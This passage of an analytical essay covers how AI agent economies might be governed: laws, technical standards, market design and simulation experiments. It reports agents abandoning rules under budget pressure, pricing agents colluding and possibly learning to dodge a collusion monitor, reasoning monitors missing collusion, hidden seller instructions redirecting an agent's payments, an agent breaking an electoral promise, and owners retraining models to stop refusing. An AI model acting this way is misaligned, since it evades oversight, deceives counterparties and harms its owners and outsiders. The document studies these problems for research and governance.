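All of these controls depend on somebody noticing a violation. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes instead that developers build agents to refuse illegal acts, even when those acts would benefit the people they work for. It bases this on the existing law of agency, under which human employees and representatives must obey the law whatever their employer wants. If this worked, one developer's training could make agents belonging to millions of owners comply without an inspector watching any of them.

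Existing laws may be a poor guide for agents that can move between jurisdictions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to an AI system. Some acts that are harmless when one person does them become harmful when done at great speed or by a huge number of agents. Agents might also learn to get round market manipulation rules, for example, because legislators wrote them for human traders. An agent that works across borders also has to know whose law applies, and its owner would have a reason to tell it that every deal takes place in the most lenient country.

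Present models do not follow rules dependably enough anyway. Across the conditions Okamoto and colleagues compared, the twelve models' rates of compliance with the purchasing rule ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent. Developers' descriptions of how they trained the models did not predict which ones would comply well. Pressure from a manager with a tight budget was enough to make agents abandon the rule. More encouragingly, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning in 96 per cent of over 6,000 violations, so an auditor who could read that reasoning would have a good chance of finding the violations.

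An owner who has the files of an open model can retrain it to stop refusing. The owner has a reason to do this whenever refusal costs money, and rivals who do it will grow faster. Training agents to obey the law therefore reduces how many violations regulators have to look for, but it can't replace penalties for owners who remove that training.

### Laws already in force

New York City has one of the older audit laws. Since July 2023 it has enforced a rule that employers must have an independent auditor check certain hiring software for bias every year, with fines of up to $1,500 a day. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had received two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. If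 all 17 were real, the city had detected about 6 per cent of them, and the expected penalty was about $88 a day at the maximum fine. An employer who saved more than that by skipping the audit had no financial reason to comply.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. Even if detection were certain, a fine that size wouldn't deter a violation that saved the company $2 million, though bad publicity might.

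The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The rules cover foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, so a company can't avoid them just by moving its headquarters. It is too early to tell how often the Commission will use these powers.

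China restricts access to its market in advance. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The authorities can block foreign services that don't comply. This approach depends less on fines, because a company without permission earns nothing from Chinese customers.

California's law and the strictest European rules both apply above a threshold of computing power used in training, and California's heaviest duties also require annual revenue of more than $500 million. This leaves regulators with only a few companies to watch, which keeps p high. If control of AI later spread to millions of owners with smaller models, most of them would fall below the thresholds. Lowering the thresholds would bring them back under the law, but regulators would then have to inspect millions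 of owners instead of a few companies.

How a law sets its penalties also affects how long it remains useful. Like a fixed treaty deposit, California's $1 million maximum penalty would soon become trivial in an economy that doubled every month, whereas a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would grow with the companies paying it.

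## Setting technical standards and market structures early

A widely used technical standard can last without an enforcer, unlike a penalty, which deters people only while somebody enforces it. Hanson's remaining proposal is to shape today's computer systems before a robot society grows out of them, and it could take advantage of this durability.

One of his examples is decentralised security. A web browser checks a site's identity by looking for a certificate from one of several dozen approved authorities, and it trusts them all equally. In 2011 an intruder broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued a false certificate for Google, which let somebody intercept the Gmail of people in Iran. Under a more decentralised design, each user would choose whom to trust, and a break-in would harm only the people who had chosen that authority. AI agents that pay one another will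 need to check each other's identity in a similar way, so the design that developers choose today could matter for a long time.

Hanson's other example, keeping a few firms from dominating an industry, seems harder, because a firm's size often depends on its costs. In 1984 the American government split AT&T's local telephone business into seven companies. By 2006 mergers had combined six of them into two firms. Advanced AI models are expensive to train and cheap to copy, which also favours a few large suppliers.

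Both examples rely on existing software being a good guide to a robot society. Hanson accepts that future software could be quite different, but he would stick with the historical pattern unless there was a good reason to expect a particular change. Large language models may be such a reason, since developers train them on data instead of writing their rules. But the models still run on ordinary servers and communicate over ordinary networks, so the comparison probably works better for the connections between AI systems than for the systems themselves.

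### How an early lead can last

The economist W. Brian Arthur helped popularise a simple model of competing standards in the 1980s. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each ball represents a firm, and its colour shows which of two standards the firm uses. Each new firm copies the standard of an existing firm picked at random, which adds a ball of that colour to the urn. If the first three new firms all choose red, the urn holds four red balls and one blue, and the next firm has an 80 per cent chance of choosing red.

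The shares eventually settle down, but nobody can predict where. Starting from one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. With R red and B blue balls in the urn, the expected final share of red is

R / (R + B).

One extra red ball at the start raises red's expected share from 50 to 67 per cent and its chance of ending up with a majority from 50 to 75 per cent. If the extra ball instead arrives after 100 draws, with 51 balls of each colour in the urn, red's expected share rises by only about half a percentage point and its chance of a majority rises to 54 per cent. To raise the expected share to 67 per cent at that stage, a promoter would have to add 51 red balls.

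The American government tried to promote a networking standard in 1990, when it began requiring federal agencies to buy equipment that supported a set of protocols called OSI. The internet's own protocols already had many users and free, working software, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

An early lead matters even more if a standard's appeal to new firms grows faster than its number of users. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, so that two red balls are four times as likely to attract a new firm as one blue. One standard then eventually gets practically every new firm, and starting with two red balls and one blue gives red about an 88 per cent chance of being that standard.

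### When people abandon a standard

In the urn model, new firms copy old ones regardless of which standard is better. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), Paul David argued that such a process could preserve an inferior standard. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. David cited US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

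Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy's tests were badly designed and that August Dvorak may have run them himself. A government study in 1956 had found that retraining was not worthwhile. They also dispute the usual story about video recorders. Sony's Betamax went on sale a year before VHS, which would have given it the advantage in the urn model, but buyers switched to VHS because its early tapes could hold a whole film and early Betamax tapes could not.

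Their general criticism is that people do leave an inferior standard when they have enough to gain. Let v be what each user would save per year once everyone had switched, r the interest rate and k the cost of switching. Users as a group gain from switching if

v / r > k.

Suppose switching to a better standard costs each user $500. If the new standard would save each user $100 a year, the saving is worth $2,000 at 5 per cent interest, and they should switch. A company that owned the new standard could offer early users a discount and recover the money later. If the saving is only $10 a year, worth $200, it makes sense to keep the old standard.

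Switching standards still requires some coordination. Railways in the American South used a wider track than the rest of the country until 1886, when the companies agreed on a date and moved one rail on about 11,500 miles of track within two days. Nobody could arrange a similar switch for internet addresses. Engineers published a larger address system in 1995 because the old one was running out of addresses, but roughly half of Google's users still connect through the old one. Networks gained little by moving early, and they found ways to share the old addresses.

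A standard can therefore last when no alternative is much better for its users, even if it has large effects on other people. A payment system that keeps no record of who authorised an agent may suit both buyer and seller, so neither would gain by replacing it, even though the missing record makes it harder for a victim of fraud to find anyone responsible. For the same reason, users may keep a standard set early to protect outsiders if it burdens them very little.

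AI could make standards much less durable. If agents rewrote software for users, and changing standards cost $5 instead of $500, even a saving of $1 a year would justify switching. Agents might also translate between two standards, so that nobody had to abandon either.

### Standards for AI agents

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 so that agents could use outside tools and data through a common interface. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 so that agents from different companies could assign work to one another. Under A2A, each agent publishes a card describing what it can do and where to reach it. *Protocols in Production* (AI Central, 2026) describes a support agent that uses MCP to look up a customer's account and A2A to pass the case to a billing agent, which can issue a refund.

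AI Central calls these connectivity standards "all but settled". IBM merged a rival protocol into A2A in 2025, and The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins* (2026) reports more than 110 million MCP downloads a month. But downloads are a poor guide to adoption, because one developer's automated tests can download the same software many times a day. Endorsements are a poor guide too. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 organisations supporting A2A, three times as many as a year earlier, but Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. An organisation helps entrench a standard by building something on it, and many of A2A's supporters may not have done so.

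The designs are also still changing. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version as a break with the earlier standard. A2A's first stable version changed the format of its messages, so a program that looked for the word "working" now has to look for "TASK_STATE_WORKING", according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. Developers would probably resist such changes if most of the economy depended on the old format, so these protocols still look plastic in Hanson's sense.

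Payment standards are even less settled, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Google has given its Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for replacing passwords with passkeys. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* explains that the newest version lets an agent buy something without the user present if the user authorised it in advance. A companion standard from Google and Mastercard, Verifiable Intent, keeps a tamper-proof log of what the user authorised.

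That log seems like a promising early choice. It should cost little to keep, and it could help a court decide whether an agent exceeded its instructions. Adding it later might mean changing the software of every shop and payment company without it. Which payment protocol leads may matter less, because Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make theirs work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

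The Linux Foundation took on an identity standard called Agent Name Service in November 2026. It gives agents names based on internet domains and verifies them with the same kind of certificates that websites use. Public logs help reveal unauthorised changes, a protection that websites adopted after the DigiNotar break-in.

This is good evidence for Hanson's view that old software structures carry over. Engineers designed the domain name system in 1983, and agents may now inherit its central points of control along with its convenience. An American company runs the registry for all names ending in .com. In 2012 American authorities used that registry to seize the domain of Bodog, a gambling site, even though it was registered through a Canadian company. They could presumably do the same to an agent whose identity depended on a .com name.

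### Who writes the standards

MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025. A2A joined in August 2026 (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). The foundation had 305 member organisations by October, including the Gates Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its top-tier members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Under30CEO's *AI Agent Interoperability Gets a Neutral Home at Last* (2026), and the chair of the foundation's board works for AWS. The board controls the budget and admits new projects, while each project's maintainers decide technical questions.

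The same companies also take part in other standards groups. Members from Google, OpenAI and CVS Health chair the FIDO Alliance's group on agent authentication, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group (Help Net Security, *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026). Visa and Mastercard also belong to a separate foundation for x402, the system for small payments between programs (Dautner, *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*, 2026).

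A reformer therefore needs to persuade only a few committees, and proposing a rule may take little more than an engineer's time. But the committees' members are unlikely to accept a rule that would lose their employers a lot of business.

Shared technical standards could reduce market concentration by making it cheaper for customers to switch AI suppliers. If switching costs a customer $50,000, its current supplier can overcharge by almost that much before the customer leaves. If a shared protocol cuts the cost to $5,000, the supplier can overcharge by only about a tenth as much. Large companies may accept such standards because they also want to win one another's customers. They could still dominate the market by having better models or cheaper computers, much as a few companies dominate email even though anyone can use its standards. A supplier could also add proprietary features to the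 shared protocol and make its customers depend on them.

### Designing markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues would use early choices to design whole markets. They accept that completely sealing off agents' markets from the human economy would make those markets useless, because agents need to deal with people and ordinary businesses. So designers have to decide how much can cross the boundary. Suppose agents trade in their own currency, and an exchange converts at most $10 million of it into dollars each day. If the currency crashed, its holders could still lose everything they had in it. But the daily limit would stop them from all selling at once and spreading the panic to other markets, so regulators would have some time to respond.

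Tomašev and colleagues also want open standards, since agents might otherwise be unable to trade across company platforms. This conflicts somewhat with the first aim, because a crash can spread further when more agents can deal with one another. The researchers would use automated overseers to freeze faulty agents and suspicious transactions, and send the hardest cases to people.

Their proposal for fairness draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user receives the same amount of an agent currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing time or access to data. A fair result passes Dworkin's "envy test", meaning nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

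Suppose two people want the same holiday flat in the same week, and each has 100 credits. If one cares much more about the beach, that person's agent could pay the other person's agent 30 credits to give way. The second person doesn't get the flat but has 130 credits to spend on something more important to them.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals, and note that people without agents would be left out. Someone could also use fake identities to collect multiple budgets. To prevent this, users might have to prove that they are unique humans, either by scanning their irises or by having existing users vouch for them.

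The design also needs an issuer that resource owners trust. A university could give every student credits for time on the university's computers, but it couldn't make Amazon accept them. Equal budgets therefore look feasible for resources that a community already owns, while a worldwide scheme would face all the difficulties of a treaty.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", markets that reward agents for contributing to a shared goal. They suggest trials such as managing a campus's electricity or allocating water among farms. If one agent's solution relies on work by three others, the market would trace and reward all four contributions. Rewarding contributions is difficult if agents can satisfy the measure of success without doing the job. If a campus paid agents for lower electricity meter readings, they might move consumption to buildings without meters. Choosing the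 goal is also a political decision, and success at one goal can harm another.

### Markets without a central operator

In all of these markets, somebody has to issue the currency or admit the agents. Blockchain designs try to avoid this by having many computers check the same public rules. Xu would let any agent join by generating a cryptographic key, without asking permission. Ruan, who works for the foundation behind a blockchain called NetX, proposes a stricter system in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026). Ruan objects to letting the same agent plan a task, carry it out and judge the result, and would give those jobs to separate agents, roughly as a constitution separates a legislature, an executive and courts.

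| | Xu | Ruan |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent gets an identity | It generates its own key | It operates as an identifiable business, with an identity tied to its hardware |
| Who checks its work | A smart contract, using a proof the agent submits | Separate agents, with disputes going to a "Judicial DAO" |
| What it can lose by cheating | Its deposit and reputation | Its deposit and access to payments |
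| Who changes the rules | Agents voting in DAOs | A political institution within the network |

Xu's design is easier to join, but it makes a bad reputation easier to escape because a new key is almost free. Ruan's design makes agents easier to trace but requires more checks on every task.

Ruan argues that building safety into the network would stop careful agents from losing business to careless ones. This holds only for agents that stay on the network, and an owner who finds the checks expensive can move to a cheaper network. The proposal is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its example, a cross-border settlement, is hypothetical.

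Speed is a problem for Xu's design. Agents may make decisions in milliseconds, while blockchains typically take seconds or minutes to confirm a transaction. Xu hopes for systems that confirm millions of transactions a second, each in under a tenth of a second, but acknowledges that current blockchains must sacrifice speed, capacity or security.

Both designs leave some central power in place. They use secure areas of a computer chip to prove which program ran, so users have to trust the few companies that make such chips. Xu would also let designated safety bodies halt a dangerous agent's transactions. That seems sensible, but somebody must choose those bodies, and whoever controls them could halt a harmless agent too.

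The people who run a blockchain can also change its rules if enough of them agree. In 2016 an attacker took about $50 million from an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. Most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that reversed the theft, while a minority kept the old record running as a separate currency. Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins, by contrast, has lasted since 2009 with no authority to defend it. Anyone can write software with a higher limit, but its coins are worth little unless other people accept them.

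Bitcoin is a small example of a rule that survives in a decentralised economy, though it has lasted less than two decades. It also shows that a decentralised design doesn't guarantee dispersed control. Two mining pools (groups that combine their computers to process transactions) have at times supplied more than half of Bitcoin's computing power.

### How much would survive the transition

Early standards can influence a robot economy only if they survive the change from the present one. Hanson expects more to survive if the change is gradual. A firm that replaces a tenth of its systems each year has to make the new ones work with the rest, while a firm that replaces everything at once can design new systems without making them compatible with the old ones.

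He thought brain emulations could make the change more gradual. Engineers would scan a person's brain and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. The emulation would remember that person's life and could do similar jobs, so firms, professions and laws might need relatively little change to accommodate it. Engineers would then gradually modify emulations, and developers of other robots might borrow parts of them. By the time other robots took over, the economy would still have many human arrangements.

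Hanson expected this order because he thought emulations were roughly a century away and other robots much further off. That order now looks unlikely. Language models already do some office work. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, but a human brain has over 600,000 times as many, and even a complete map is not a working emulation.

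But language models are more like emulations than like the robots Hanson had in mind. They learned from human writing, follow instructions in ordinary language and can use websites designed for people. Amazon's shopping agent goes through another retailer's normal checkout, and the new identity standard uses existing domain names. So far AI agents have mostly fitted into existing arrangements, although they have no human past to make them attached to those arrangements.

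That could change quickly once AI systems do most of the design of other systems. They might replace a message format overnight, because they could rewrite the software at both ends. Property records, currencies and domain names would be harder to replace, since people and courts also rely on them. Somebody who wants lasting influence should therefore probably focus more on who can vouch for an agent, what record its purchases leave, and whether its owner can switch suppliers than on how agents format their messages.

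Even the gradual route might not keep concentration low. Hanson expected most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, because employers could copy the best worker as many times as they liked. He thought labour markets would come to resemble today's product markets, with a few main suppliers. AI companies can also copy their best systems cheaply, so dispersing an industry now may have little lasting effect unless something continues to offset that advantage, such as low switching costs.

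## Experiments with rules in populations of AI agents

Researchers have tested small versions of some of these proposals on simulated agents, though nobody can yet try them on a large AI economy. In simulation, researchers can run the same economy with and without a rule, which nobody can do with a country.

### People regulating simulated robots

In an early set of tests with human regulators, *Regulating Highly Automated Robot Ecologies* (Shen, Al Khemeiri and colleagues, 2017) had 48 students and research staff manage 300 simulated driverless cars. Each participant set road tolls for 25 minutes to keep the traffic moving. Some could change the tolls as often as they liked, while others had a small budget for changes. Half of the participants dealt with cars that planned routes as if the roads were empty, and the rest with cars that learned from past delays.

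When nobody could change the tolls, the learning cars did much better than the simple ones. But the best combination overall was simple cars with a limited toll budget. Unlimited power to change the tolls made the results for simple cars worse, apparently because participants kept making changes before they could see the effect of the last one. With learning cars, the amount of power participants had over the tolls made no significant difference.

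In a second study, 40 people set water prices for eight simulated flats. Tenants whose devices could learn were worse off when participants had any power to change prices than when prices stayed fixed. A third study added congestion warnings to the traffic game. With warnings, traffic flowed less well for participants who had simple cars and a limited budget, and only 3 of 12 worked out where most cars were headed, compared with 9 of 12 without warnings.

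These were short games with inexperienced regulators, so they don't show that weak regulators do better in general. They suggest that learning agents are hard to regulate because the regulator has to predict how the agents will respond to a change, and then how they will respond to one another's responses. Researchers have since replaced the hand-written robots with language models, and have often replaced the human regulator with a program or a vote among the agents.

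### Sharing a fishery

In 2024 Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, in which five agents fish from the same lake. The fish they leave double in number before the next round, up to the lake's capacity, so agents that catch too much destroy their own supply. Even the best models of the time kept the fishery going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to agents' inability to reason about the long-term effects of their catches. The models of 2024 are now obsolete, but the game remains a common test.

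Penalties seem to help agents share a resource. In laboratory experiments by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, people who couldn't talk to one another achieved about 37 per cent of the best possible result. Talking alone helped them a good deal, and they achieved 97 to 100 per cent when they could talk repeatedly and punish anyone who took too much. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) reports that Dante repeated the experiment in 2025 with five language-model agents. The agents reached 100 per cent with agreements and penalties, but failed when they could only talk.

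### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the five agents write the fishery's laws. After each round of fishing, they could propose a law as a short computer program, see a preview of its effects and vote on it. A law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, fine agents, move fish between their accounts or expel a member. Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in 12-round games, with 40 runs per condition.

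In the easiest version, the lake could supply 50 fish a round and the agents needed 35. Groups that could make laws finished without anyone starving in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 52.5 per cent for groups that could only talk. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the difference is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons.

In the hardest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 fish, enough for four agents. Only one of the 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and none of the groups without them did. The agents often proposed expelling members but almost always voted against it. When Rehm let the models reason at greater length, 27.5 per cent of groups succeeded, mostly by expelling members. The same proportion succeeded when they began with a shared reserve of 100 fish, and nearly all of those groups kept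 all five members. When one agent could enact laws without a vote, 15 per cent of groups succeeded, which was not a significant improvement.

Rehm also asked agents to vote on different versions of a law that expelled a member. When the preview named a member whom the law would expel at once, 8 per cent of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would happen only in a later round, and the preview named nobody, 55 per cent were. Most voters mentioned the later expulsion in their reasons, so they had noticed it. People who want a rule that will hurt some members might therefore have more success if they propose it before anyone knows who those members are.

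Small changes in wording could have large effects. Under severe scarcity, a note about duty to the community led agents to approve their own expulsion 91 per cent of the time. When the note instead told them to act in their own interest, the figure was 2.5 per cent. It is hard to say which figure, if either, would apply to agents that worked for real owners.

Rehm's results also don't show that agents obey laws better when they have written them, because the comparison groups had no laws. A fairer test would impose the same laws on another group. Ruan and Zhang cite research on people, including a 2016 experiment by Abatayo and Lynham, as evidence that rules are better obeyed when those bound by them make them. But Abatayo and Lynham found no difference in how much people took from a shared resource whether they voted for a rule or the experimenters imposed it. A difference appeared only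 when the voters could also talk beforehand.

### AgentCity's test of separated powers

Ruan and Zhang designed AgentCity to test Ruan's proposed separation of powers. Agents would write the rules for each job as smart contracts, software would carry them out, and human owners would bear the penalties for their agents' actions.

The plan is for 200 agents to work on ten projects over 200 rounds, drawing on a shared pool of funds. About 15 per cent of the agents would be hostile from the start. At round 100, the researchers would add 15 more hostile agents, remove 20 with good reputations and declare one finished project a failure. They would compare four economies, with ten runs of each:

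| Economy | Rules and enforcement |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Emergent | Rules stated in prompts |
| Structural | Agents write rules, and smart contracts enforce them |
| Full | As in Structural, with financial rewards and penalties and simulated human judges |

Ruan and Zhang registered their predictions in advance. They expect the full system to complete more than 80 per cent of its projects and the baseline to complete fewer than 40 per cent. If the full system completed fewer than half, they would count that prediction as false.

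In April 2026, AgentCity described its experiments as still in progress and reported only pilot studies with five agents. In September, Rehm noted that it had still reported no completed evaluation. So there is no evidence yet that AgentCity's separation of powers works.

Ruan and Zhang plan to measure whether agents comply more in the structural economy than in the emergent one, and call the difference an "endogenous compliance premium". But the two economies differ in both who writes the rules and how they are enforced, so even a successful experiment couldn't separate the two effects. People would also write the basic rules, and the agents couldn't amend them. With ten runs per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences.

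### Collusion and manipulation in simulated markets

Pricing programs can keep prices high without communicating. Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with simple learning programs, and later studies found similar behaviour in language models, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts. The usual explanation is that each firm expects its rivals to retaliate if it cuts its price.

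Firms can also collude by dividing up the market. Suppose two firms can each make two products at a cost of $40 an item, and the price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it that the firms make in total. If they compete, each firm makes 40 units of each product, the price is $60, and each firm's total profit is $1,600. If each leaves one product to the other, it makes 60 units of its own product, charges $70 and makes a profit of $1,800.

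Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested two ways to prevent collusion. Each market had two products and two firms. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, in same-model and mixed pairs. One set of firms had no rule, and another had a written ban on collusion in its prompts. A third set faced a program that watched for signs of collusion and could issue a warning, fine a firm or suspend it from the market. Each condition had 90 runs.

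| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The penalties worked much better, as expected from the deterrence condition. The lowest fine was 35 per cent of a firm's profit for the round. In the example above, that would be $630 for a firm that gained $200 by colluding, so detecting about a third of violations would be enough to deter it. The program still imposed 427 fines across the 90 runs, so the threat of a fine didn't always deter firms.

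This looks different from the toner experiment described earlier, in which most models obeyed a plain command and some obeyed less once they learned of a small, unlikely fine. But a buyer can easily check whether a supplier has a certificate, whereas a firm told not to collude has to judge whether its own profitable habits amount to collusion, and may not recognise that they do. The fines for collusion were also much larger relative to the gain, and a program checked the market every round.

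The study's main weakness is that the researchers measured collusion by concentration and specialisation, the same two things the program looked for, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid triggering the program. The firms also received a report on their status every round, while the written ban never changed, so some of the benefit could have come from the feedback. New firms could not enter the market and undercut them, as they might in a real one.

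Reading agents' reasoning may not reveal collusion either. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites work by Lee and Park in which such monitoring missed it. By contrast, the models that bought uncertified toner nearly always mentioned the rule they were breaking. An agent can keep prices high without ever describing this as a plan in its reasoning. The paper instead tests for the enforcement that defines a cartel, by checking whether firms would punish a rival for cutting prices.

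The evidence is mixed on whether agents running different models collude less than agents running the same model. Keppo and colleagues found that they do, according to the same paper, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found no reliable difference between same-model and mixed pairs.

Sellers can also manipulate the agents that buy from them. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which some businesses made false claims or hid instructions in their messages. When businesses used hidden instructions, GPT-4o sent all its payments to the dishonest ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which rewarded fast sellers over good ones. The study measured these weaknesses but didn't test a law against exploiting them. A rule that made agents wait for several offers would be fairly easy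 to try.

### Economies with few imposed conditions

In all these games, the researchers decide in advance what the agents will compete or cooperate over. In *AI Agent Economics* (August 2026), Zhang and Shang tried to leave more of this to the agents. They put six identical agents in each simulated world and gave each one 38 units of energy. An agent used 3 units a day, plus a little whenever it called its model, and dropped out when it had none left. It could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but there were only three a day. The agents could talk, vote and give one another energy, and nobody told them what strategy to follow.

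Zhang and Shang ran 24 of these worlds for 25 simulated days with GPT and DeepSeek models, whose versions they don't specify. Agents made gifts and loans, and sometimes traded votes for access to puzzles. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won the election, gave all three puzzles to others and later admitted breaking the promise. In a separate world without puzzles, the agents talked and held elections but never gave one another energy. That was a single run, so it isn't strong evidence that agents need productive work before they will trade.

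The main experiment tested whether an elected office matters when its holder has no power. In six worlds the winner decided who got the puzzles, and in another six the agents held the same elections but a program assigned the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality in both puzzles and energy on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one agent has everything. Giving the winner real power raised their combined measure by 0.085, a result that only just met the standard of evidence they had set in advance (p = 0.025). Real power had some benefits too, as fewer days passed without an assignment and the longest time any agent went without puzzles was shorter.

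In four other worlds, agents could no longer drop out for lack of energy. They made only one transfer in total, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered. They still competed in elections and made 36 promises about puzzles, of which they kept nine. The results changed little when Zhang and Shang deleted the instruction to survive or replaced political titles with neutral symbols.

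This seems to conflict with Rehm's finding that one sentence could completely change a vote, but Rehm's notes told agents what to care about, while Zhang and Shang removed words and left the incentives in place. Designers of an agent economy should probably pay attention to both instructions and incentives, and be especially careful not to mistake a title for control over something the other agents need.

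### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether a rule lasts. Rehm's fishery lasted 12 rounds, and Zhang and Shang's worlds lasted 25 days. The agents never had successors who might drop a rule, and the economies hardly grew, so competition had little time to remove anything.

The agents are also less varied than they seem. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and more runs with that model would mostly repeat it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that agents' behaviour can change with the description of a game even when its incentives stay the same. Results from a few models and one set of prompts may therefore not carry over to newer models, or to agents instructed by many different owners.

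Most of these experiments also lack separate owners. One experimenter usually controls every agent, so no separate owner can retrain, sell or move an agent that obeys a costly rule. When an agent starves, no person loses money. AgentCity would add and remove agents halfway through and give them separate owners, but the owners would be simulated.

### A test of whether rules last

A better test would let groups with different rules compete. Suppose ten groups of 20 agents trade with one another, all with the same mix of models. Researchers randomly choose five groups that must check every large purchase. This rule protects outsiders from fraud but slows a group's growth. Agents that do well can pay for copies of themselves, bankrupt ones disappear, and newcomers choose which group to join.

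The table shows the selection model's predictions if nobody can move between groups. It assumes that the wealth of groups without the rule doubles every ten rounds and that groups with the rule start with half of all wealth.

| Share of growth that the rule costs | Predicted share of wealth after 12 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 47% |
| 5% | 49% | 33% |
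| 20% | 46% | 6% |

After 12 rounds, even an expensive rule would look almost as successful as a free one. With 200 rounds, researchers could probably distinguish a 20 per cent cost from none, though a 1 per cent cost would still be hard to detect. Each run would take about 40,000 agent decisions, as many as an AgentCity run.

The researchers would then vary the price of moving to another group. If moving were free, the rule might disappear faster because agents would leave to avoid the checks. But free movement could preserve the rule if customers preferred to deal with groups that made the checks. Gürerk and colleagues found something similar with people in 2006. In each round, participants chose between a group that let members punish free-riders and one that didn't. About a third chose the group with punishment at first, but by the end nearly everyone had moved there because its members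 cooperated more and earned more.

Parts of this design already exist. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gives language models the same choice between groups with and without penalties. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) has two groups share one resource and lets agents punish only members of their own group. If all ten players take the maximum, each gets 10 points, compared with 30 if nobody takes anything. But each point an agent leaves in the pool returns only 0.3 points to that agent, so a group that restrains its members mostly benefits its rivals. Both designs lack growth, in which success determines how many agents later follow each rule.

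It would also help to let some groups vote for their rule and impose the same rule on others, to test whether it matters that agents chose the rule themselves. Halfway through, the researchers could stop enforcing the rule in some groups and replace the original agents with newer models in others. If followers of a costly rule kept more than their predicted share of wealth in both cases, that would be much better evidence that the rule lasts than high compliance in the first few rounds.

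Real people could own the agents and keep the agents' earnings. The owners would then have a reason to retrain an agent that followed an expensive rule, or to move it to a group without such a rule.
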